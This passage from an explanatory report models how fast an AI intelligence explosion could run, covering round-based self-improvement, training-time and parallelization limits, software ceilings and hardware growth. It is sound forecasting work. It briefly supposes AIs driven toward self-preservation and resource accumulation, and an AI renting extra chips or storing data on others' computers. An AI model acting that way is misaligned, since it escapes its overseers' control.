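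Reports from engineers could overstate how much AI speeds up research as a whole, because someone who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to test it. The figure could also pass 15% and later fall back. As AI takes over more tasks, each gain in capability speeds up a larger part of the work, which strengthens the self-improvement loop. But if extra labour can do little to make up for a shortage of experiments, experiments become the scarcer input as AI labour grows, and the same gain in capability adds less and less.

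## How long each round of improvement takes

In the continuous growth equation, an AI becomes a better researcher as soon as it finds a better algorithm. In practice, someone has to test the idea first, and often a company has to train a new model. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can take three months or more. Ord argues that these delays largely determine whether a finite-time singularity is possible. A singularity requires the gains from successive rounds to add up to infinity in a finite total time.

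### Why large gains are not enough

When a microphone picks up its own speaker, the howl grows in steps, because the sound needs time to travel back to the microphone. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. A smooth equation is accurate enough for steps that short, but a step in AI research can last for months. Ord therefore models growth round by round:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

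where Aₙ is the AI's ability after n rounds and f(Aₙ) is the gain in the next one.

If every round takes the same time, no f can produce a singularity, because by any given date the AI has finished a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount. In the smooth equation with f(A) = A², ability reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the AI instead adds A² once per round, starting from 1, its ability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This grows as an exponential of an exponential, but it is finite after every round.

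A smooth equation with a delay behaves the same way. Suppose the rate of progress today depends on how good the AI was three months ago. Progress over the next three months then depends only on levels the AI has already reached. Those levels are all finite, so the AI's level can't become infinite in that time. The same argument applies to each three-month period after that.

### Two sums

Ord next lets the rounds differ in length. Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n. He proves that there is a singularity exactly when

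T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and the gains in A have an infinite sum.

If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite sum, ability has a ceiling, however many rounds there are. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one, the AI passes every finite level of ability after some number of rounds, and all the rounds finish by a fixed date.

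Ord calls the requirement on time the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The requirement on gains is the *boundlessness condition*. On fixed hardware, gains of 10% a round meet it, and so do gains of 10%/n in round n, because software can improve without limit in both cases.

Doing far better than necessary on one condition can't make up for narrowly missing the other. Ord illustrates this with a pair of examples:

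- Round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A.
- Round n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds 1/n to A.

Starting from 1, the multiplying AI reaches 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in just over two units of time. It never has a singularity, because its generation times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have an infinite sum. The adding AI reaches only about 3 in the same time, and about 70 after 50 units. But its generation times add up to about 100.6 units, and by then it has passed every finite number.

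AI progress is often measured in doubling times, which combine the length of a round (its generation time) with the size of its gain. If every round takes three months, and software improves 2-fold in the first round, 4-fold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth, the doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. As this pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but there is no singularity because each round still takes three months. Ord suggests it may be good to require frontier companies to report their generation times as well, especially for pretraining (the long first phase of training) and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

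### When each round is 10% shorter

Suppose the first round takes three months, each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, and every round improves software by 10%. The rounds last 3 months, 2.7 months, 2.43 months and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30 months. Infinitely many rounds fit into that time, so software has a singularity at month 30. The end of this schedule is absurd, since after 100 rounds software is about 14,000 times better than at the start, 35 minutes remain, and the next round takes three and a half minutes. Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec used shrinking rounds to model AI that speeds up its own chips.

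If no round can take less than a week, the rounds stop getting shorter at round 26. Round 25 takes 7.3 days and ends almost 28 months after the start. Round 26 would have taken 6.6 days, so it and every later round take a week instead.

| Month | Rounds finished, no floor | Software level | Rounds finished, one-week floor | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 15 | 4.2 | 15 | 4.2 |
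| 29 | 32 | 21 | 30 | 17 |
| 29.9 | 54 | 172 | 33 | 23 |
| 30 | infinitely many | no value | 34 | 26 |
| 36 | – | – | 60 | 304 |
| 48 | – | – | 112 | 43,000 |

The floor on round length removes the singularity, but once rounds reach that floor, software still grows by 10% a week, or about 140-fold a year. At the pace of the first round, it would grow by 46% a year.

Generation times can also shrink toward zero without producing a singularity, though growth may still be extreme. If round n took 3/n months, an infinite number of rounds would take infinite time. But the AI would finish about 12,000 rounds by month 30, and if each round improved its software by 10%, the software would then be around 10⁵¹² times better.

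### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

The simplest smooth equation with this kind of growth is dA/dt = A log A. To solve it, let u be the natural logarithm of A. The growth rate of A is then u, and since the growth rate of A is also the rate at which its logarithm rises, du/dt = u. The logarithm grows exponentially, so A grows as an exponential of an exponential:

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

Starting from 2.7, A passes 1,600 after two units of time, 500 million after three and 10⁶⁴ after five. If dA/dt = A^1.1 instead, then from the same start A becomes infinite after about nine units of time, but has only reached about 8,500 after five.

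Ord describes how such an equation might arise. If there are A AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, because researchers learn a little from each other, then total progress is proportional to A log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, despite his association with the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this equation to one that reaches infinity. However, only a narrow range of smooth equations grows this way. Ord admits that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push progress out of that range, and that he would have treated the possibility as "something of an interesting footnote" if progress were really smooth.

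Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity is much more likely when improvement happens in rounds. If each round has a minimum length, growth follows this pattern whenever the percentage gains rise without limit from round to round. Ord therefore regards this pattern, which the economists' power law leaves out, as the default form of faster-than-exponential growth.

The length of each round affects what counts as an explosion. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli counts growth as an explosion only if each 1% improvement in technology raises the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage. In that model, every explosion is also a singularity. If the technology level A increased by A log A per unit of time, it would eventually overtake every exponential but would still fail the test. Its growth rate, log A, would rise forever,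 but each 1% increase in A would raise that rate by a smaller and smaller percentage.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and designing better pretraining takes months. An AI agent can take just seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the program that lets a model use tools and work through a task. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that kept rewriting its scaffold without changing the model would probably soon run out of improvements.

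If there is a floor on how long a round takes, and each round brings a constant percentage gain, Ord expects progress to go through four phases. At first, human researchers set the pace and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds speed up towards machine speed and growth is faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, AI approaches some upper limit and growth levels off. The example with the one-week floor includes only the second and third phases.

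A minimum time for each improvement would matter sooner if progress accelerated faster. In the earlier example, with r = 1.2 and software initially doubling once a year, a 1% improvement takes about five days at first and 2.6 days once software is a thousand times better. If no 1% improvement could take less than a day, the smooth equation would remain accurate until software was about 16 million times better. Ho and Whitfill's average estimates imply much faster acceleration. With those values and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the one-day minimum would take effect when software was only about six times better.

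### What a few years of data can show

An AI's ability might grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, ability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the time in months. It reaches about 1,300 times its starting level after a year, but it is finite at every date. Under the economists' equation, by contrast, rising growth rates mean that a singularity is coming.

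Ord's warning about measurements over a finite period also applies to generation times. In the example with shrinking rounds, the first 25 rounds are the same with and without the one-week floor. A singularity depends on all later rounds, and a shortfall in one period can be made up in another. Near the borderline, small differences in trend lead to different outcomes, and measurements of AI ability are too rough to detect them. Ord would supplement these measurements with evidence on whether the feedback is getting stronger or weaker, and on how quickly and how far generation times can fall.

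He also cautions that progress could be dangerously fast even without this kind of acceleration. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, a company would make a decade of progress every year.

### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

The most obvious limit on how short a round can be is the time it takes to train a new model. In Forethought's 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms can shorten training as well as improve the result. Suppose a training run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A company could use the whole gain to train a more powerful model in the same two months. It could instead cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. If each run is somewhat faster than the last, they argue, training time could eventually approach zero. They conclude that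 training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

They add that the length of today's training runs is partly a commercial choice. Developers weigh the cost of computing power against the value of finishing sooner, and when progress is very fast, a model that takes months to train may be out of date before anyone uses it. Some improvements, such as better prompts, better scaffolds and short periods of fine-tuning, need no new pretraining.

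By Ord's theorem, "somewhat faster" is not enough for a singularity. If the nth run takes 3/n months, for example, the runs shrink toward zero but their total length is infinite. The total is finite if each run is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage, but the shrinking would have to continue indefinitely. After ten halvings, a two-month run would take less than an hour and a half. Ord expects training times to reach some limit that developers can't lower. Eth and Davidson don't claim that the improvements could go on forever, so the disagreement is mainly about how much progress would come before the limit.

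Davidson estimated the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. His central estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before research becomes twice as fast. With retraining, it has to double about six times, because the company needs one more doubling to halve its training time. Each doubling then takes about 89% as long as the one before, instead of 87%. Retraining has a larger effect if research would otherwise become twice as fast after a single doubling, because the number of doublings then rises from one to two.

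His simulations give longer delays. They start when AI has just taken over all AI research and progress is already about ten times as fast as today. The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinite in the model.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace of research | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
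| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson attributes the difference to whether training runs have already become shorter when the simulation starts. His simpler calculation assumes that they shorten as AI gradually speeds up research, while the simulation with a 100-day run assumes that automation arrives before anyone has shortened them. Splitting the hardware also adds to the delay, since half of the computing power goes to retraining, leaving half for research.

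He concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs become shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining prove large. The estimates assume a company can still spread a shorter run efficiently across its chips, and he warns that otherwise the delay could be much longer. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how strongly slow processes such as training would limit progress.

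### How many researchers can work at once?

Adding researchers can't always speed up a slow process. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but they would need to have one already.

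Trammell calls tools for dividing, coordinating and combining researchers' work *parallelization technology*. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work together on one project. In Trammell's model, useful research effort is limited by the supply of researchers or by this technology, whichever is scarcer.

The duplication parameter λ in the usual growth equation reduces the benefit of extra researchers but doesn't eliminate it. In Trammell's model, extra researchers stop helping once their number reaches a ceiling, which rises only as technology improves.

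He gives two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. First, experiments consist partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. On fixed hardware, experiments could get shorter only if the software needed fewer steps in sequence. Second, researchers have to coordinate. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and divide themselves among promising ideas.

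Trammell distinguishes three cases after AI has automated research:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort. The ceiling doesn't matter, and the usual result holds.
2. It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still explodes, but more slowly.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

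A small change to the continuous equation gives rough numbers. Suppose the ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once already limits research and grows as S^θ. The supply of AI researchers on fixed hardware grows in proportion to S. If θ is below 1, the ceiling therefore rises more slowly than the supply, and progress accelerates only if θ × r is above 1. The table uses the earlier example with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and a starting pace of one doubling a year.

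| θ | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | singularity after 14.4 years |
| 0.9 | singularity after 36 years |
| 0.83 | software doubles every year |
| 0.7 | each doubling takes 6% longer than the last |

An explosion in this model therefore requires an r above 1, because progress slows down when r is below 1, even if all the researchers can work at once. Whether an r above 1 is enough depends on θ. An r of 1.9 allows acceleration for any θ above 0.53, while an r of 1.07 requires a θ above 0.93.

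Existing estimates of r contain little information about θ. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up, so that the supply of researchers has been the tighter limit. If so, the historical data come from a period when the ceiling had little effect, and they can't show how fast the ceiling would rise if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold.

The ceiling on how many researchers can work together could also rise when AI takes over. New copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and they can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects that this could bring a large one-time increase in the ceiling, though it would still be finite. Automation could also speed up research without adding researchers, because each AI could become more intelligent. AI researchers could eventually be more varied in their thinking than a human team,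 although copies of today's models tend to share the same biases.

Hardly anyone has tried to measure the ceiling, so Trammell doesn't claim that it will prevent or even delay an explosion. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and comparing how far they get from the same starting point in the same amount of time. Holding both constant could separate the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would give an estimate of how fast the ceiling can rise.

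## The best software a fixed machine could run

Software on any real machine has a ceiling, which the continuous growth equation leaves out. The machine's memory can hold only finitely many programs, and no program can do better on a given set of tasks than the best of them. On fixed hardware, the percentage gains must therefore have a finite sum, even if r starts far above 1. In practice, it matters more whether the ceiling is twice the current level of software or a trillion times that level.

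### Counting the programs

A memory of N bits has 2^N possible states. All of an AI's software, including its weights and stored data, has to fit in that memory, so the machine can run at most 2^N different programs. If every program were scored on the same finite set of tasks, with a time limit, there would be a highest score. If each round of self-improvement raises the score, no program can appear twice, so there can be at most 2^N rounds. The gains from all the rounds, multiplied together, can't exceed the highest score divided by the first one.

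In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian use this finite set of programs to define an ideal for AI. A chess program that always finds the right move is useless if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, so they call an agent *bounded-optimal* if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. They construct such agents for a simple class of machines, using automated mail sorting as their example.

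The argument holds only while the hardware stays the same. If an AI can rent more chips or store its results on someone else's computer, N grows. New information alone does not invalidate the argument. An AI can read and experiment forever, but what it remembers has to fit in its memory, so eventually it must delete something to make room.

The measure also has to stay the same and give each program a single finite number. In head-to-head matches, program A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, so an AI could keep replacing itself with a "better" program forever. On a measure such as the average number of tasks between failures, a program that never fails has an infinite score.

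Finally, the test has to be bounded, because given unlimited time, two programs might each solve infinitely many problems, and counting solutions would not show which is better. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, mentions the view that intelligence has no upper bound, because a pattern can always involve more variables. That may be true of intelligence in general, but a fixed machine can't store a pattern with more variables than its memory can hold.

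None of this shows how far away the limit is. For a machine with one gigabyte of memory, 2^N has 2.4 billion digits, too large to be a useful limit on the number of improvements. A commenter under *Why AI may not foom* argued that a program 25% as efficient as the best possible one can double its efficiency only twice. But a program that is a billionth as efficient as the best one can double its efficiency about 30 times, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth for AI. Another commenter pointed out that better compilers had made typical numerical programs only about 8 times faster over three decades, while better methods had made some physics simulations about 1,000 times faster. The first human-level AI would probably use many new and unrefined algorithms, so it might have a lot of room to improve.

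The first commenter added that finding the most efficient program is uncomputable in general. For a finite test with a time limit, it is computable in principle, because one could run every program. In practice there are far too many programs to run, so an AI might stop improving long before it reached the best one.

### Yampolskiy's case for limits

Some programs do converge quickly when they improve themselves. A supercompiler is a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster, and it can also rewrite itself. Yampolskiy suggests that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, for a combined gain of about 24%, and that after a few more passes it would gain nothing. The gains stop because a faster supercompiler makes the same kinds of changes, only sooner. The AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun also levelled off after finding the improvements within their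 reach. To keep improving, an AI has to become able to find new kinds of improvement.

Yampolskiy collects many other arguments against unlimited self-improvement, several of which rely on impossibility theorems. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it has a property such as high intelligence. Löb's theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system can't prove its own soundness, so an AI couldn't prove that everything an equally powerful successor concludes is true. These theorems would limit an AI that accepted only changes backed by a proof. Researchers usually test a change and accept some risk of error, so the theorems bear more on whether people could trust a self-improving AI than on how far it could improve.

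He also cites a proof by Mahoney that the information content of the nth program in a self-improving series grows no faster than log n, because anyone could reproduce that program from the first one and the number n. After a million rounds, the series has gained at most about 20 bits. But information in this sense is different from ability. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game is short but far too slow to be useful, and a much more useful program might contain little extra information. The proof also covers only a closed system, whereas AI researchers learn from experiments and new data.

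He also argues by contradiction that a program can't rewrite itself to solve a problem it couldn't solve before, because the original program could then solve the problem by rewriting itself. The argument shows only that "solve" needs a time limit. A program that would need a thousand years to solve a problem directly might spend one year designing a successor that solves it in a day.

Two of his more ordinary arguments are more relevant to real improvement. One is that it can be hard to tell whether a change is an improvement. A new version may be better at chess but worse at poker, and nobody has a good test for intelligence far above the human level. The other is that small bugs can build up over generations until they cause failures or distort the AI's judgement of its successors. Similar problems already occur on a small scale in the speedrun, where two older models mistook lucky measurements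 for progress and people missed one bug for months. Such errors could slow or reverse self-improvement well before it reaches any theoretical limit.

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy also predicts that self-improving AIs will all end up with the same design, however different they were at the start. He calls this convergence theory an intuition. If intelligence has an upper limit, he argues, the AIs will all reach it eventually, then shorten their code to gain speed until each finds the smallest program with that level of ability. The result would be a practical relative of AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes ideal decisions but needs infinite computing power. He expects the AIs' goals to converge too, because of drives such as self-preservation and the accumulation of resources.

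He allows that the AIs might not converge if intelligence has no limit, if several equally short programs reach that limit, or if the AIs specialise in different environments. The last exception seems likely to be common, because different chips and tasks generally have different best programs. The shortest program is also often not the fastest, since storing a table of answers takes space but saves time. Two AIs could also both seek resources for quite different purposes.

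Yampolskiy thinks AI is probably very far from its limits. An AI that reached them would still seem superintelligent to people today, even though it had improved by only a finite amount.

### Lower ceilings

Ord points out that growth in an intelligence explosion might stop long before the limits of intelligence itself, which discussions often assume it would reach. The table shows four of the possible ceilings he lists and what it would take to get past each.

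| Ceiling | Why progress could stop there | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an ideal reasoner has to do experiments and can't predict some chaotic systems | Nothing |
| Hardware paradigm | The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limits | A new kind of hardware |
| Algorithmic paradigm | The best neural network may be far below the best program for the same computing power | A new kind of algorithm |
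| Training data | Existing data lack much of what people know but can't put into words | New data, for example from experiments |

An AI on a fixed machine can improve only its software, and it may stop short of the best program for its chips. It could stop at the best neural network, or at the best one that the available data can produce. Ord adds that limitations in the starting AI may stop it even sooner. If so, two intelligence explosions could end at different levels, contrary to Yampolskiy's theory. Growth could also stop for years and resume when someone invents a better kind of algorithm.

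Data may limit an AI most when it learns mainly from its own output. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a result by Zenil which implies that self-training language models can't improve without bound unless they keep receiving information from outside or can construct symbolic models. The survey therefore treats "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" as separate claims.

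### A growth model with a ceiling

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated how large an explosion could be before it reached the limits of software. Their simulation holds computing power constant and starts when AI takes over all the research at an AI company. Thirty AI researchers replace each human one. Each is as capable as the human but thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold.

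The simulation counts an improvement as one doubling of software if it is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months by this measure, and that software improvements account for half of all AI progress and growing computing power for the rest. A year of AI progress at the recent rate is therefore worth two years of software progress, or eight doublings.

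Each doubling time follows from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Both p and r already allow for the fixed supply of computing power, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. The simulation draws its inputs from these ranges:

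| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Five AI researchers surveyed about the initial speed-up estimated, on average, a factor of 5 for AI progress as a whole, which corresponds to a factor of 10 for software alone. A simple economic formula gave 15, and two other methods based on researchers' guesses gave 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

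For r, they start with the estimate of 1.4 from computer vision and make adjustments like those in Forethought's earlier report. They also lower the result because researchers would have no new scales of hardware to design algorithms for, which gives 1.7. They then reduce it to 1.2 to allow for the progress that people and weaker AI would make first. Their range runs from a third of this value to three times it (0.4 to 3.6), with equal weight on equal percentage changes. About 58% of that weight is above 1, which explains their estimate of a 60% chance that progress will accelerate at first. Ho and Whitfill's central values of 0.4 to 0.6, which also allow for scarce computing power, are at the bottom of the range.

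### Six to sixteen factors of ten

The distance to the ceiling is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden use human learning as a reference point. They assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸ calculations, while a human brain uses about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. That would make AI training 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, though they allow for a factor anywhere from 100 to a million.

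Human learning could itself be more efficient. They guess how much each of the following changes would add:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the network | 10–100,000× |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3–10× |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10× |
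| Better learning algorithms | 3–30× |
| Direct communication between AIs | 3–10× |

The first row has the most explicit reasoning. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text per parameter. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller network with more data could match a brain's performance using about 30,000 times less computation.

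The low guesses multiply to about 10⁴ and the high ones to about 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10¹⁰, because 10¹⁴ seems extremely high to them and they may have counted some gains twice. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

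Human learning is an imperfect comparison for software on a fixed machine, because the brain's hardware and software evolved together. The brain's efficiency therefore does not prove that a program on today's chips could match it.

### Explosive growth that converges

Progress leads to a singularity only if r stays above 1. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings to the ceiling, where r₀ is its starting value. Progress therefore stops accelerating a sixth of the way to the ceiling if r₀ is the median of 1.2, and 58% of the way if r₀ is 2.4.

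The next table shows the calculation for r₀ = 2.4, with the other inputs at their medians. The ceiling is 11 years of AI progress away, or 88 doublings.

| Doublings completed | Months since the start | r | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 11 days |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.6 days |
| 30 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 13 hours |
| 51 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 5 hours |
| 70 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 20 hours |
| 80 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 39 days |
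| 84 | 35 | 0.1 | 6 years |

For three and a half months, software seems to be heading for a singularity. Then the doublings start to take longer, and the 88th would take about 12,000 years.

Burtsev derives the same straight-line fall in a different way. In a simple model, the ease of finding improvements is a power of the fraction of the distance to the limit that remains. If the strength of the feedback stays constant, the reproduction number, which corresponds to r, falls in a straight line to zero. More generally, Burtsev proves that self-amplification must end before the limit if the feedback stays bounded while improvements become infinitely hard to find. A scientific advance could move the limit further away.

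The straight line is a convenient assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say it could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if many improvements require huge experiments. They might also stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling, which would make the explosion larger.

### Years of progress in a single year

The simulation gives these probabilities:

| AI progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
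|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. With every input at its median, the formula gives about 35 doublings in the first year, or a little over four years of AI progress. For comparison, GPT-2 came out three years before the first version of ChatGPT. Six years of progress would multiply effective compute by a million. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate that this increase could turn 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million that are more capable and think at 120 times human speed.

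They think 30 years of progress can't happen in one year without a radically new approach to AI, because it would take 30 factors of ten.

Two variations of the model give similar results for three years of progress. If the company uses part of each gain to shorten its training runs, the probabilities hardly change. Progress accelerates more slowly but also slows down more gradually afterwards. If automation arrives gradually over five years, the chance of at least three years of progress in one year is 59%, and the chance of at least ten is 32%. The ten-year figure is higher than in the original model, probably because this variation starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

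Neither variation sets a minimum time for a doubling, although five-hour doublings are hard to believe because training and experiments take time. Ten years of progress in one year requires a doubling every four and a half days on average, and three years of progress in one year requires one every 15 days. If every doubling took at least a week, a year could contain at most six and a half years of progress. The model also sets the elasticity between researchers and computing power to 1, and a lower value would make r fall sooner.

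### How much support the distance has

Davidson and Houlden guess that better learning algorithms could bring a 3- to 30-fold gain. When their forecast appeared online, one reader objected that its formal presentation gave a misleading impression of how much evidence there was. The reader asked why the gain should not be 300-fold or 3 million-fold, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer.

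Davidson agreed that this guess was especially weak. He had asked various people how large such gains might be and had others review the answers. He thought he had probably understated the uncertainty, and added warnings about guesswork to the report. But he said the report did have some evidence about the size of an explosion. For example, r may already be below 1 when AI takes over, and ten factors of ten is a large improvement by the standards of most technologies.

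The history of AI provides little evidence about the upper end. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden found was about 100-fold, for models at the level of GPT-2. Another reader pointed out that this figure measures the reduction in computation needed to match an old model. The forecast depends on how much better a model could become with the same computation, which might leave more room for improvement. Davidson accepted the point and said that he knew of no data on such gains.

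He then reran the simulation with a limit of up to 16 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, instead of up to 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years of progress rose by roughly ten percentage points. Raising the limit therefore matters mainly for the most extreme outcomes, but a much lower limit would affect the others too. If the best software for the machine were only 100 times as efficient as the first automated researcher, even three years of progress would be impossible without more hardware.

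## Hardware that grows at a pace set from outside

AI companies keep adding chips. Suppose their stock of hardware grows at a constant rate h that AI does not affect, because investors, chip factories and power stations set the pace. Software research that would slow down on fixed hardware then settles at a steady rate of growth. Research that would accelerate even on fixed hardware does so much sooner. For the first year or two, it can be hard to tell which is happening.

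### New gains every round

In the round model, a 1% gain in intelligence produces a k% gain in software in the next round. When hardware grows as well, each round's gain in intelligence is the software gain g plus the hardware growth h, so

next software gain = k × (g + h)

The gain stops changing once it reaches

g = kh / (1 − k)

The table takes k = 0.5 and gives the software gain in each round, in per cent.

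| Hardware | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Growing 10% a round | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Growing 10% a round | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.98 |
| Growing 10% a round | 30 | 20 | 15 | 12.5 | 11.25 | 10.04 |

On fixed hardware, research improves software by about 20% in total and then stalls. If hardware grows 10% a round, the new chips keep the gains going, and software eventually improves by about 10% a round too, whatever the first gain was.

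The closer k is to 1, the more software growth each new chip produces. With k = 0.9, the growth rate of software settles at nine times that of hardware. With k = 1, it never settles, and the gain rises by h every round (10%, 20%, 30%). Adding percentages like this is exact for continuous growth rates and approximately right for small gains.

### The steady rate in continuous research

In the continuous equation, research effort is S × H, so it grows at the rate g_S + h. When growth is steady, software grows r times as fast as research effort. Therefore g_S = r × (g_S + h), which gives

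g_S = rh / (1 − r)

If hardware triples every year, h is 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. For r = 0.5, g_S equals h, so software triples every year too. For r = 0.8, g_S is 4h, so software grows by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, every year.

| r | Software on fixed hardware | Software when hardware triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | growth slows down | settles at 3-fold a year |
| 0.8 | growth slows down | settles at 81-fold a year |
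| 0.9 | growth slows down | settles at about 20,000-fold a year |
| 1 | steady exponential growth | growth rate rises forever, without a singularity |
| 1.2 | singularity after 14.4 years | singularity after 3.6 years |

The last row uses the earlier example with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and a starting pace of one doubling a year. The simple equation dS/dt = c × H × S belongs in the row for r = 1, which is why software reached 1,100 times its starting level in three years when hardware doubled every year.

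Growth of 20,000-fold a year is implausible, since training runs take time and software can improve only so far. It would also take years to reach that rate. If λ is 0.6, r is 0.8 and software starts out doubling every year, growth takes about 2.5 years to reach ninefold a year, which is half the final rate for these values when both are expressed as continuous growth rates.

If research also needs computing power for experiments, the numbers change, but software can still grow at a steady rate. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on that computing power, an r of 1.2 is too low for acceleration on fixed hardware, but if hardware tripled every year, software would settle at ninefold growth a year.

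### When the chips stop coming

Suppose hardware has grown steadily for years and then stops. In the round model with k = 0.5, the next software gains are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, and software ends up only about 10% better than it was when the last chips arrived.

The continuous equation predicts a gentler decline. The growth rate t years after the stop is

g(t) = g_S / (1 + λht)

where g_S is the steady rate before the stop and h is the old growth rate of hardware. The rate halves after 1/(λh) years, whatever the value of r. If λ is 0.5 and hardware had been tripling every year, that is 1.8 years. The table shows how much software improves in each year.

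| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of hardware growth | 3-fold | 81-fold |
| 1st year after the stop | 2.4 | 33 |
| 2nd | 1.8 | 11 |
| 3rd | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 4th | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 5th | 1.4 | 3.6 |

With r = 0.8, software still improves nearly 40,000-fold in the five years after the last delivery of chips. During the first of those years, people might well call this an explosion, although growth is already slowing.

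If r is above 1, software growth keeps speeding up after hardware stops growing. In the r = 1.2 example, if hardware tripled for two years and then stopped growing, a singularity would come after about 4.7 years, compared with 3.6 if hardware had kept tripling.

### How fast hardware is growing now

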